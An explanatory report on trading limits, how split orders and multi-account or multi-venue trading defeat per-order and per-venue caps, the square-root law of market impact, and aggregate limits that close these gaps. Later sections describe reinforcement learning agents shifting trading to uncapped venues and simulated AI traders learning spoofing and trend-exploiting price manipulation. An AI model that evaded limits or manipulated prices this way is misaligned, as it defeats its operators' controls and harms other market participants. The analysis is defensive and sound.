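# How Split Orders Defeat Trading Limits, and What Aggregation Closes the Gaps

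## What a trading limit counts and who enforces it

A trading limit is a fixed numerical cap on a trader's orders, positions or rate of sending orders. Exchanges, brokers and regulators use these caps partly to catch mistakes, such as an order with an extra zero, and partly to keep any one trader from building up enough of a market to move its price. The second purpose concerns a trader's total, but most caps apply to something smaller, such as a single order or the holdings in a single account. A trader can therefore stay within every cap and still reach the total that the caps were meant to prevent.

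### Participants and instruments

An account is a broker's record of one customer's cash and holdings. The broker passes customers' orders to a venue, an exchange or other system that matches buyers with sellers. A clearing firm guarantees its customers' trades to the clearing house, the body that stands between buyer and seller until the buyer has paid and the seller has delivered. Anyone with an account at a broker that has a clearing guarantee can trade on Globex, the electronic platform of the American exchange operator CME Group, according to the company's *CME Globex Reference Guide*.

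Futures, options and swaps take their value from an underlying, such as a share, a barrel of oil or a bushel of corn. A future is an agreement to buy or sell the underlying at a fixed price on a set date. Physically settled futures end in delivery of the goods, and cash-settled futures end in a payment of the price difference. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell the underlying at a set price. A swap is an agreement to exchange payments, such as a fixed price for whatever the market price turns out to be. The two parties often make it privately, or "over the counter". Someone who wants to profit from a rise in the price of natural gas can use any of the three.

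### The main caps

A cap on order size rejects any single order above a set number of shares. MIAX (2023), which operates the stock exchange MIAX Pearl Equities, sets this cap at 25,000 shares unless a member chooses its own figure between 1 and 1,000,000. A cap on order value limits the order's total price instead. A $1 million cap would reject an order for 12,000 shares at $100 each, even though that is well under 25,000 shares.

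A price collar rejects orders too far from the current price. Matrix Executions' *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2022) says the broker rejects an order for an option trading between $5 and $100 if its price is $1.00 or more "through the market", so when sellers ask $20, a bid of $21 fails. CME Group's *Limits and Banding* describes a collar on Globex that is a band of fixed width around the last price. The band shifts with each price change so that the market does not lock up in a rapid rise or fall. This kind of collar limits each step of a price move but not the total move. For some products, a daily price limit caps the total.

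A position limit caps how much of a contract or asset one trader may hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, allows a speculator 1,200 corn contracts in the spot month, when the contract nears delivery, and 57,800 outside it (*Position Limits for Derivatives*). The CFTC sets each spot-month limit at or below a quarter of the supply it estimates is deliverable, because a trader who holds contracts for much of that supply could force other traders to pay inflated prices.

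Firms and exchanges also cap positions within the day, and these caps need a rule for counting orders that have not yet been filled. Cboe's *Pre-Trade Limits* gives the sell-side rule for Cboe's futures exchange, which adds open sell orders to executed sales and subtracts executed purchases for the current trade date. A trader who has sold 500 contracts today, bought 200 and has 300 more on offer counts as 600. Contracts carried over from yesterday are not counted. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, explains that an accurate start-of-day position is hard to assemble in time when a firm trades through several channels, and describes such a cap as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading.

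An order-rate cap limits the number of messages a trader can send per second. CME Group's *Messaging Controls* sets the threshold for new orders at 500 a second, measured over three seconds. Above that rate the exchange rejects further messages, and above 750 a second it ends the session (the trader's connection). A share-of-volume cap, or maximum participation rate, limits a trader to a percentage of the total volume traded. With a 10 percent cap, a trader may buy up to 200,000 shares on a day when 2 million change hands.

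### What a learning agent is

A learning agent is a trading program that learns its rule for acting from rewards, whereas a conventional algorithm follows a rule that a programmer wrote. The agent's state is the information it has at a given moment, and its action is what it does next. The reward is a number that scores the result, usually profit minus some penalties. Training repeats this cycle many times, on past prices or in a simulator, and adjusts the program to make actions that led to higher reward more likely.

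Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, built a currency trader along these lines. Its state consists of the last 24 hours of market data and ten numbers describing its own portfolio. Its ten actions include adding to a position, reducing it, closing it and reversing it. The program observes the price at the close of one hour, trades at the open of the next, and receives a reward with eleven components once that hour closes. The full version finished training on euro-dollar data with a cumulative return of 57.09 percent, but Saidd measured this on the training data, so it is not evidence of profit in a live market. The comparisons between versions are more useful here. Extra penalties in the reward did not consistently improve performance. An agent with all ten actions earned more than one with three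 but took more risk for each unit of return.

Such an agent does not account for a limit unless its designer puts one into the state, the reward or the set of actions. The technique, called reinforcement learning, is already in commercial use. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, reports in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that some market participants use it to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention.

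### Where a cap can sit

The innermost place to enforce a limit is the agent's own set of allowed actions. Action masking removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses. Suppose the program gives buying a probability of 50 percent, holding 30 and selling 20, and one more purchase would breach a cap. The mask sets buying to zero and rescales holding to 60 and selling to 40. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for masking, which began as a fix for strategy games with complicated rules, and shows that it matters more as the number of invalid moves grows. Saidd's mask tests margin, the deposit that a leveraged trader must hold against losses. It applies both while the agent gathers experience and while the training program computes the values the agent learns from. Otherwise, the agent could learn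 to value a position because of a move it can never make.

An action mask can test only the information its designer gives it. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes an example from outside finance, in which an agent could legally perform an action named "off" only a limited number of times. The mask allowed the action only when forecast consumption exceeded a threshold. Without a mask, the agent failed to learn an effective policy, but the mask tested the forecast and not the number of uses. Similarly, a trading mask that reads one portfolio's holdings has no information about a second portfolio.

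All of a firm's orders leave through its order gateway, software where a pre-trade check can block an order before it reaches the market. Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to run price collars, caps on order value and volume, and message limits, and to include every order in the calculation immediately. It also requires the collars to work over a period of time as well as order by order, which partly fixes the moving-band problem. Exposure controls apply "where appropriate" to clients, instruments, traders, desks or the firm as a whole, so a firm has considerable freedom over what it adds together. ESMA expects the blocks to be "hard", meaning that a trader cannot override them alone, and recommends "soft" ones with lower thresholds that only raise an alert.

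In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer past a credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate". Brokers must also reject orders of erroneous size, either one by one or over a short period, and must control these checks themselves. European law similarly requires a broker that gives clients direct access to a venue to run its own checks, separate from the client's. *Market Access Rule*, a set of findings from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists failures by firms that left certain order types out of their price checks and firms that had unreasonable aggregate daily limits for institutional customers. Even a diligent broker adds up only the orders that customers send through it.

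The exchange sees every order on its own venue, whichever broker sent it. FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the UK regulator's handbook, requires venues to apply collars and caps on order value and volume for each instrument. In a survey by FIA (2025), CME Group said that clearing firms must set a margin limit, in money, for each trading firm, which CME enforces at its gateway. They may also set a position limit, in contracts, for each customer account. The matching engine, the computer that pairs orders, enforces the position limit.

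A regulator's position limit, by contrast, legally prohibits holding more than a certain number of contracts, whichever route the orders took, and enforcement may come long after the trade. The CFTC's limits cover 25 core commodity futures and the contracts linked to them. They generally apply to a trader's combined position across exchanges and the swaps market, and traders must add up the positions in accounts under common ownership or control.

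### The counting scope

The same number can therefore mean very different things. What decides its effect is the counting scope: the accounts, venues, instruments and stretch of time over which a limit adds things up. If a cap of *L* contracts applies separately to each of *A* accounts on each of *V* venues, the most that one trader can hold is

*L* × *A* × *V*.

A limit of 1,000 contracts per account per venue lets a trader with five accounts on three venues trade 15,000. The same limit applied to the trader's combined total across accounts and venues would allow only 1,000. The total allowed also multiplies if a future and a swap on the same underlying have separate counts, or if the count restarts each morning.

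Real limits differ a great deal in this respect:

| Limit | What it adds together | What it leaves out of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| MIAX order-size cap | The shares in one order | Every later order |
| CME Group order-rate cap | Messages in one session over three seconds | The trader's other sessions |
| Position limit on a CME customer account | One account's position in a product | Other accounts, other exchanges |
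| CFTC corn limit, spot month | Positions across exchanges and swaps | Cash-settled contracts, which have a count of their own |
| CFTC natural gas limit, cash-settled, spot month | Positions on one exchange | Other exchanges, and swaps |

The last two rows show that even a regulator with authority over a whole market may choose a narrow scope. In the spot month, a speculator may be long 1,200 physically settled corn contracts and another 1,200 cash-settled ones. Outside the spot month, the CFTC adds the two together. In natural gas, the cash-settled limit is 2,000 contracts on each exchange that lists them, plus 2,000 in swaps, so a trader using swaps and two exchanges could hold 6,000. A trader with no physically settled gas contracts may hold 10,000 on each exchange and 10,000 in swaps, or 30,000 in total. The rules deliberately allow these positions, so the 2,000 figure can greatly understate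 how much a trader may hold.

### Ordinary splitting and splitting that defeats a limit

Splitting an order is not in itself suspicious. Large investors do it routinely, because a big order sent all at once uses up the best prices on offer. The whole amount a trader intends to trade is the parent order, and the pieces sent to market are child orders. iason's *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), a consultancy's overview, describes programs that take a parent order with a time horizon and a maximum participation rate, then decide how much to send, when and where. ESMA lists such slicing first among its examples of algorithmic trading. Splitting is common enough to show up in market data. Buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and sells follow sells, for a long time, and Lillo, Mike and Farmer proposed in 2005 that order splitting causes this pattern. *Can we infer microscopic financial information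 from the long memory* (2023) tested their prediction on more than nine years of Tokyo Stock Exchange data, detailed enough to follow individual traders, and confirmed it quantitatively.

The first difference between ordinary order splitting and splitting that defeats a limit is the total traded. Suppose one investor may buy at most 100,000 shares a day. A fund that buys 80,000 shares in forty orders stays within the limit. If the fund instead buys 300,000 shares through four accounts, 75,000 in each, it defeats the limit even though each account stays under 100,000.

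Rules on splitting orders also differ in whether they depend on the trader's purpose. In December 2025 the options exchange Nasdaq PHLX adopted a rule that members may split an order only to seek the best execution of the whole order. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2025) gives the exchange's reasons, including that traders had split orders to get round rules on maximum order size. FINRA's *5290. Order Entry and Execution Practices* covers conduct with the "intent or effect" of splitting an order, but only where the primary purpose is to increase commissions, rebates or similar payments, so a broker who splits purely to stay under a size cap would fall outside it. ESMA's test for hard blocks concerns conduct, and requires that traders not be able to get a blocked order past the block by slicing it.

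A test based on the purpose of splitting an order is hard to apply to a learning agent. If training on profit has led the agent to send many small orders, perhaps nobody at the firm chose the split or knows why it happens. A limit on the combined size of the orders can be applied without knowing their purpose. ESMA expects firms to apply volume and value limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent, mainly to catch faulty slicing and runaway loops. But this check requires a parent order, and an agent that makes a new decision every minute about whether to buy a little more may never have one.

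## Why prices respond to the total traded

A program's trades move the price whether or not it ever sets out a parent order. Price impact is the price change that a trader's own buying or selling causes. At any moment, sellers on an exchange offer a limited number of shares at the best price, more at the next price up, and so on. A buyer who takes everything at the best price must pay the next price for any more, and sellers who have just sold tend to raise their next offer. Few shares are usually available at the best price. *The “double” square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports only about one ten-thousandth of a day's volume there for the most liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which is 1,000 shares if investors trade 10 million a day.

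Someone who wants a million shares buys them in pieces, and the price rises as they buy. How far it rises depends on the total, and hardly at all on the size or number of the pieces.

### The square-root law

Researchers who measure the impact of parent orders mostly find that it follows a square-root law:

*I* = *Y* · *σ* · √(*Q* / *V*)

- *I* is the average price change between the start and the end of the parent order, as a percentage of the price.
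- *Q* is the number of shares in the parent order.
- *V* is the number of shares that change hands in the whole market in a day.
- *σ* is the daily volatility, which measures how far the price typically moves in a day, also as a percentage.
- *Y* is a plain number, usually between 0.5 and 1, that researchers estimate from data.

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2 percent and a daily volume of 10 million shares, and a fund buys 1 million. Then *Q*/*V* is 0.1, and its square root is 0.316. With *Y* equal to 1, the impact is 2 percent × 0.316, or about 0.63 percent. A $50 share would end up about 32 cents higher.

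Because of the square root, impact grows more slowly than order size. The first 250,000 shares raise the price by 0.32 percent, and the remaining 750,000 raise it by another 0.32 percent. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write that the law typically holds for orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume, so this example is at the edge of its range. They also give 0.5 as the commonly reported value of *Y*, which would halve the full order's impact to 0.32 percent.

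The formula has no term for how long the buying takes. A fund trading at 0.1 percent of market volume needs ten times as long to buy its million shares as one trading at 1 percent, yet according to Bouchaud and colleagues both move the price by essentially the same amount. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, adds the condition that the trader's share of volume must not be too large.

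The law also describes an average over many parent orders. On any one day, other people's trades and news usually move the price more. Bouchaud and colleagues cite a measurement in which the average impact was about one third of the scatter around it. A supervisor therefore can't determine one fund's impact from one day's price chart, which is a good reason to limit the quantity traded rather than the price move.

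### A million shares in a hundred orders

Now suppose the fund's broker caps each order at 10,000 shares. The fund sends 100 child orders, each within the cap. Bouchaud and colleagues note that the square-root law also describes the price while a parent order is still in progress, so the average path looks like this:

| Child orders sent | Shares bought so far | Average price rise so far |
|---|---|---|
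| 1 | 10,000 | 0.063% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.089% |
| 25 | 250,000 | 0.316% |
| 50 | 500,000 | 0.447% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.632% |

*Q* in the formula should be the whole million shares, which gives an impact of 0.63 percent. Using a single child order instead gives 2 percent × √(10,000 / 10,000,000), or 0.063 percent. That is the impact of a fund that buys 10,000 shares and stops, so it does not show that the cap has made this fund harmless. Multiplying 0.063 percent by 100 gives 6.3 percent, which is ten times too much because it treats every child order as if it were the first. The second order adds only 0.026 percent to the price, and the hundredth adds about 0.003 percent. In general, with *N* equal pieces, the single-piece figure is too small by a factor of √*N*, and the sum of the single-piece figures is too large by the same factor.

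A tighter cap changes nothing. At 5,000 shares per order the fund sends 200 orders, and *Q* is still a million.

Maitrier and colleagues worked out how the impacts of child orders combine. Each child order has a square-root impact, which then fades roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the time elapsed. Much of the effect of the early orders has gone by the time the later ones arrive, and the remaining effects add up to the impact of the whole order. The formula includes a correction that rises from 0.31 for two child orders towards 1 for a very large number, so finer slicing does not reduce the impact. The formula fits well up to about the fiftieth child order, after which impact levels off, perhaps because other traders notice the buying and offer more shares. The square-root law may therefore somewhat overstate the effect of a hundred orders.

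### How good the evidence is

Most early estimates each came from one firm's records of its own trades. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) lists fourteen earlier measurements, from shares, futures, options and Bitcoin, with samples of between 12,500 and 8 million parent orders. Each estimates the exponent *δ* in *I* ∝ *Q*^*δ*, where *δ* = 1 would make impact proportional to size and *δ* = ½ gives the square root. The results lie between 0.4 and 0.7, most close to 0.5. But a firm's records cover only the trades it chose to make, so the sample could be biased.

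Sato and Kanazawa avoided this problem by using every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019. Kyoto University lists the paper as published in *Physical Review Letters* in October 2025. The data show which virtual server, a kind of account, sent each order. The exchange limits how many messages one server can send, and fast traders may run several servers to get round the limit, so the researchers first had to work out which servers belonged to the same trader. If one server submitted an order and another cancelled it, they assigned both to one trader. They then counted each unbroken run of purchases, or of sales, by one trader in one day as a parent order.

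For each liquid stock, they averaged the price change over parent orders of similar size and fitted the exponent. The mean exponent was 0.489 across 2,299 stock samples and 0.493 across 1,293 individual traders. To measure the error from limited sample sizes, they ran the same procedure on simulated data with an exponent of exactly ½. Correcting for that error raised the mean across stock samples to 0.500. The average value of *Y* was 0.842, with volatility measured by the day's high-low range, which would put the impact in the example at about 0.53 percent.

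This is by far the strongest evidence for the law, though it comes from one exchange. The researchers' definition of a parent order also suits the problem of the learning agent. They found the law by adding up what each trader did, without knowing what any trader intended. A program that decides every minute whether to buy a little more would produce the same kind of run.

A smaller test on American data supports the same conclusion. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reconstructed 1,012 parent orders from the public record of trading in Apple shares by identifying periods of at least a minute in which buying or selling dominated. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out proportional impact but is too wide to determine the exponent precisely. When Vasaikar randomly shuffled the direction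 of the trades, the share of parent orders that moved the price in their own direction fell from 86 percent to 51 percent, about what chance would produce. The test covers only one stock, and the public record does not identify traders, so a reconstructed order may combine the trades of several people.

Maitrier and colleagues randomly reassigned the trader identities in the Tokyo data and rebuilt parent orders from the scrambled records. These artificial orders followed the same square-root law as the real ones. Orders reach the market anonymously, so the price responds the same way whoever sent them, and a trader who divides a purchase among several accounts should expect the same impact as from using one.

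### Why a square root

Economists have traditionally expected impact to be proportional to quantity, as in Kyle's widely used 1985 model. Some still suspect that the square-root relationship is an artefact. Bouchaud, chairman of the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, explains their reasoning in the column *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*. A trader with a good forecast might buy at a steady rate for as long as the price is forecast to keep rising. The quantity bought is proportional to time, while prices typically move in proportion to the square root of time. The price change would then be proportional to the square root of the quantity even if the buying had no effect on the price.

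He answers that in Tokyo the law holds for each trader separately, whether informed or not. This is a good but indirect answer, since nobody recorded why each trader bought. Random orders are a better test because they contain no information. Maitrier and colleagues mention a 2010 experiment in which such orders moved prices much as other orders did, but its results are unpublished.

If trading itself moves the price, we still need to explain why the move grows with the square root of the amount traded. Bouchaud has long favoured an explanation based on "latent liquidity", meaning people who would sell at a higher price but have not yet placed an order. Suppose the number of shares on offer at a distance *x* above the current price is Γ*x*, so that more sellers come forward the further the price rises. The total on offer up to that distance is then the area of a triangle, Γ*x*²/2. A buyer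 of *Q* shares must push the price until Γ*x*²/2 = *Q*, which gives *x* = √(2*Q*/Γ), so moving the price twice as far takes four times as many shares.

The numbers do not fit this appealing picture. It implies that impact is proportional to size for small orders and to the square root of size for larger ones, but Bouchaud concedes in his column that the change happens at sizes a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the theory predicts. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) supports the general idea by removing one feature of trading at a time. The exponent of ½ disappeared only when traders were stopped from splitting their orders or when new offers were stopped from replacing those already taken, and it remained when price limits were imposed.

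Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, offers a rival theory, which derives the law from the fact that price changes are close to unpredictable, and should be so with or without any one investor's trades. Bouchaud and colleagues object that the market would then have to work out which anonymous orders belong together. They add that under one reading of the theory, a parent order placed long after the trader's previous one should depart from the law, and their own fund's data do not seem to show that. The cause is still open, and Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, say there is no consensus on it. Bonart and his critics still agree on the law itself, in which a trader's impact depends on the total traded.

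### Linked assets

Trading one asset also moves the prices of others, an effect called cross-impact. If two oil contracts usually rise and fall together, heavy buying of one raises both, partly because traders who see a gap between the prices buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one.

The usual way to write this down is with a matrix. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the quantities that a trader buys of two assets, with sales as negative numbers. The price changes are

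Δ*p*₁ = Λ₁₁*q*₁ + Λ₁₂*q*₂

Δ*p*₂ = Λ₂₁*q*₁ + Λ₂₂*q*₂

or, for any number of assets, Δ*p* = Λ*q*. The diagonal entries, Λ₁₁ and Λ₂₂, give each asset's effect on its own price, and the others give the cross-impact. *Convex Modeling of Price Cross-Impact over Time* (2026) builds the matrix from two ingredients. The first is each contract's impact on itself, which is larger for volatile contracts and smaller for heavily traded ones. The second is a matrix of correlations between contracts, which fills in the rest. The cost of the trades is then *q*ᵀΛ*q*, each quantity multiplied by the price change it meets.

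Suppose buying 10,000 units of either contract raises its own price by 1 cent and, because the correlation is 0.9, raises the other's by 0.9 cents. To keep its impact to 10 cents, a firm caps purchases at 100,000 units in each contract. An agent that buys 100,000 of each stays within both caps, but each price rises by 10 + 9 = 19 cents. With a single cap of 100,000 across the two contracts, neither price could rise by more than 10 cents from purchases alone. If the agent instead buys 100,000 of one contract and sells 100,000 of the other, the effects nearly cancel and each price moves by only 1 cent.

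Some cross-impact matrices permit arbitrage, which here means buying and selling back for an average profit from one's own impact. *How to build a cross-impact model from first principles* (2020) shows that a matrix rules this out if it is both symmetric, so that Λ₁₂ = Λ₂₁, and positive semi-definite, so that the cost *q*ᵀΛ*q* is never negative. *When is cross impact relevant?* (2023) compares such matrices with a diagonal model, which sets every cross term to zero and so treats each asset alone. The diagonal model also rules out arbitrage, but the impact it predicts can depend on how the trade is described. It can give different impacts for buying two contracts and for buying a package that contains both, although these are the same transaction. Similarly, whether a trade falls within separate caps on separate contracts can depend on how it is described.

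*Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (2025) measured the effect in a pair and a trio of highly correlated shares. Impact ran in both directions and faded with time. Including the cross terms improved predictions, and a square-root form predicted better than a linear one, so the matrix above is a simplification, most useful for small trades. For options, the evidence here is theoretical. *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game* (2026) predicts that buying a put, which gains when the underlying falls, also raises the price of the matching call, which gains when the underlying rises, because demand for either can signal that large price moves are coming.

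### A limit that splitting cannot defeat

Suppose a trader sends *n* orders of sizes *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, where sales are negative. A cap *c* on each order means |*q*ᵢ| ≤ *c* for every *i*. As with separate limits on each account and venue, the total allowed is the cap times the number of pieces, *n* × *c*, but here nothing restricts *n*.

Now apply one limit to the sum:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ| ≤ *L*

The weight *w*ᵢ converts each order into a common unit, so a contract for 100 shares has a weight of 100 (options need more care, because their weights change with the price). Splitting an order cannot defeat this limit. If a trader replaces one order *q*ᵢ with two smaller orders, *a* and *b*, where *a* + *b* = *q*ᵢ, they contribute *w*ᵢ*a* + *w*ᵢ*b* = *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, exactly what the original order contributed. The sum stays the same however many times the trader divides the order. Moving the exposure to a different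 instrument doesn't change the sum either, because the weights convert it into the same number of units.

Conversely, any limit that splitting cannot defeat must be a limit on the total. Suppose a rule gives the same answer however a trader divides a given amount. Any two sets of orders with the same weighted total are both ways of dividing a single order for that total, so the rule must give the same answer for both. The rule therefore depends only on the total. If it also treats purchases and sales alike, and allows every total smaller than one that it allows, it has the form |Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ| ≤ *L*.

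Purchases and sales cancel in this sum, so a trader who buys 300,000 shares and sells 300,000 has a total of zero. A firm that also wants to limit gross exposure can add a cap on Σ |*w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ|. Splitting an order into smaller orders in the same direction changes neither sum.

The square-root law gives a way to choose *L*. To keep average impact at or below some level *I**, solve the formula for *Q*:

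*L* = *V* × (*I** / (*Y* · *σ*))²

With the earlier figures and a ceiling of 0.2 percent, *L* is 10 million × (0.2 / 2)², or 100,000 shares. Halving the ceiling to 0.1 percent cuts the limit to a quarter, 25,000 shares. On a day when volatility doubles to 4 percent, 100,000 shares would move the price by 0.4 percent, so a limit set when volatility is low can be too loose when it rises. The calculation also requires a period over which to add up the orders.

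### What a cap on each order still does

If price impact vanished at once, small orders with gaps between them would do no lasting harm, and the case for capping the total traded would be weaker. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, describe the three kinds of impact that researchers usually distinguish. Temporary impact affects only the trade that causes it, permanent impact stays in the price, and transient impact fades gradually. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, after a parent order ends, the price typically falls back to well below its peak, and close to where it started if the trader had no special information.

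Pausing between purchases therefore lowers the peak impact. If the fund in the example buys 500,000 shares, waits for the whole effect to fade, and then buys the other 500,000, the impact peaks twice at 0.45 percent instead of once at 0.63. Trading more slowly without pausing helps much less, since impact is about the same at 0.1 percent of market volume as at 1 percent. Hafsi and Vittori point out that waiting is also risky, because the price may move against the trader in the meantime. The impact may also not fade completely. In a later column, *Markets never forget*, Bouchaud argues that it can leave prices away from fundamental value for a long time.

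A cap on the size of each order is most useful against mistakes. Suppose someone means to buy 10,000 shares but enters an order to buy 1,000,000 immediately at any price. If only 1,000 shares are available at the best price, the order would go on to buy at higher and higher prices. The square-root law doesn't predict the damage, because it describes purchases spread out enough for new sellers to appear. A cap of 10,000 shares would block this order. It would not stop a faulty program that sends a 10,000-share order over and over, since each order passes the check.

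The cap can also give the firm time to stop the buying. In Tokyo, Maitrier and colleagues found that parent orders of about a tenth of daily volume typically took around 90 minutes, and some took all day. At the 90-minute pace, the fund's 100 orders would go out about every 54 seconds. If the firm also limited the total to 250,000 shares, the buying would stop after 25 orders and about 23 minutes, with the price up by 0.32 percent. But those Tokyo traders chose their own pace. At 500 orders a second, CME Group's threshold for new orders, a program could send all 100 in a fifth of a second. The delay is dependable only if another cap, on the rate of orders or on the share of volume, slows the program.

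## How a capped learning agent shifts its trading

A cap removes some of a learning agent's options, and training then finds the most profitable one that remains. If the cap covers one venue and the agent can trade the same contract on another, it usually makes the most profit by doing the rest of its trading there. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it, because of how profit depends on the total traded.

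### A cap on one of two venues

Suppose an agent can buy a contract on venue A or venue B, and the two venues share one price because other traders quickly close any gap. The agent correctly forecasts that each contract is worth 300 cents more than its current price. Each contract it buys, on either venue, raises the price by 1 cent. Buying *x* contracts in total therefore costs about *x*²/2 cents in price impact, and the profit in cents is

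300*x* − *x*²/2

The hundredth contract adds about 200 cents to this profit, the three-hundredth adds almost nothing, and any further contracts reduce it. The best total is 300 contracts, which earns 90,000 − 45,000 = 45,000 cents.

| Cap | Contracts bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300, in any split | 300 cents | 45,000 cents |
| 100 on venue A | 100 on A, 200 on B | 300 cents | 45,000 cents |
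| 100 on each venue | 100 on A, 100 on B | 200 cents | 40,000 cents |
| 100 on the sum | 100, in any split | 100 cents | 25,000 cents |

The cap on venue A leaves the agent's profit and the price unchanged, because the agent has many equally good ways to divide 300 contracts between venues and the cap rules out only some of them. Separate caps on both venues reduce the total, but a third venue with its own cap of 100 would bring it back to 300. The cap on the total across venues cuts the price rise to a third.

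Tightening the cap on A makes B more attractive. When the agent stops at 100 contracts on A, its next contract on B adds about 200 cents. If it has to stop at 50, its next contract on B adds about 250 cents.

The example assumes each contract moves the price by the same amount, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Square-root impact would change the most profitable total, but profit would still depend only on the total, so moving purchases to B would not reduce profit.

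### How training produces the shift

Suppose the agent buys in lots of 10 and has three actions: buy on A, buy on B, and hold. Early in training it gives them probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Once it has 100 contracts on A, an action mask rules out buying there, so the probability of buying on B rises to 67 percent and that of holding to 33 percent. The mask therefore moves trading towards B before reward has any effect.

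Many training methods raise the probability of an action that earned more than the average for its situation and lower the probability of one that earned less. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) uses such a method to train a program that divides a large sale among prices and times. In the example, buying the next lot of 10 on B earns 1,950 cents and holding earns nothing. If the agent buys with probability 67 percent and holds with probability 33 percent, the average is about 1,300 cents. Buying on B therefore earns about 650 cents more than average and holding about 1,300 less, so each update makes buying on B more likely.

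Each additional lot earns less than the one before. The lot that takes the agent from 290 to 300 contracts earns 50 cents, and the next one loses 50 cents. If training goes well, the agent stops at 300 contracts, as it would have without the cap. Replacing the mask with a penalty for exceeding 100 contracts on A gives the same result, because purchases on B carry no penalty.

### Why the agent needs to observe the total

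A trained agent chooses its action from its state alone. If the state is the same on two days, the agent acts the same way on both, or at least with the same probabilities, even if the firm's total position is very different.

Suppose the firm limits itself to 300 contracts overall. On half of all days another desk already holds 250 of them, and on the other half it holds none. The agent observes only its own holdings, the time and the price. To stay within the firm's limit every day, it would have to buy at most 50 contracts, even on days with room for 300.

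Subtracting a penalty from the reward after each breach does not solve the problem, because the agent cannot tell which days will bring the penalty. Buying 300 contracts earns 45,000 cents minus half the penalty on average, while buying 50 always earns 13,750 cents. The agent therefore keeps breaching the limit unless the penalty exceeds 62,500 cents, in which case it buys 50 every day. An agent that observed the other desk's position could avoid every breach by buying 300 when the limit allowed it and 50 otherwise, earning 29,375 cents on average.

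Even detailed designs tend to leave out information about other accounts. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Its state includes the waiting orders at several prices, recent order flow, its own inventory, and the queue position of each of its orders, but nothing about any other account. That is reasonable for a study of one trader, but if a firm copied the design for ten traders, none of the ten programs would have information about the others.

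Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, tested how extra information affects a learning market maker. They put it in a simulated market with a second program that was splitting a large order into equal pieces. One version of the market maker saw only its own inventory and the order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. Trading alone, it had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of about 129. When the split order ran at about 1.8 times the rest of the market's volume, the ratio fell below −90.

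Another version of the market maker also received a number that was 1 while the second program was buying, −1 while it was selling and 0 when it was absent. After 140 training runs, the market maker's median inventory was 0 when the program was absent, 6 while it was buying and 4 while it was selling. Holding more makes sense while a large buyer pushes the price up, but not while a large seller pushes it down. The extra number changed the agent's behaviour, but training had not yet taught it the right response to a seller. By analogy, giving an agent the firm's total lets it respect a limit on that total but does not guarantee that it will.

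### Learning to move a price

For about a decade, researchers have studied learning traders mostly to find out whether a program trained on profit would begin to manipulate prices. In the early work, the designers gave the program manipulative actions to choose from. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, gave a simulated trader a set of honest actions and a matching set of manipulative ones. The manipulative actions were forms of spoofing (placing a large order and cancelling it before it trades, to mislead others about supply or demand). In their model, a shortage of sellers could block an honest purchase, and spoofing could remove the obstacle. The agent had only to learn when spoofing was more profitable. A cap on one venue blocks purchases in a similar way, but the alternative, buying on another venue, can be entirely legal.

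In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave an AI trader no strategy. The trader could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments in a simulated market with 900 other traders. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, began with 10,000 random sequences of these actions. In each round it kept the 400 most profitable, combined parts of them to make new sequences and made random changes. It ran for 1,500 rounds, simulating 15 million markets in total.

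In the winning sequence, the program bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. Other traders in the simulation expected recent rises to continue, so the price kept rising after the program had nearly stopped buying. The program then sold at the higher prices. Every order was for a single share, so no cap on order size could have prevented this. A cap on the total position could have, but the model did not include one.

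Mizuta ran the whole procedure only once, with an identical set of traders in every trial, so the program found the best sequence for one particular market. The result also depends on the traders following trends. The model gave their trend-following rule a weight of up to 100, compared with at most 1 for their estimate of the share's true value.

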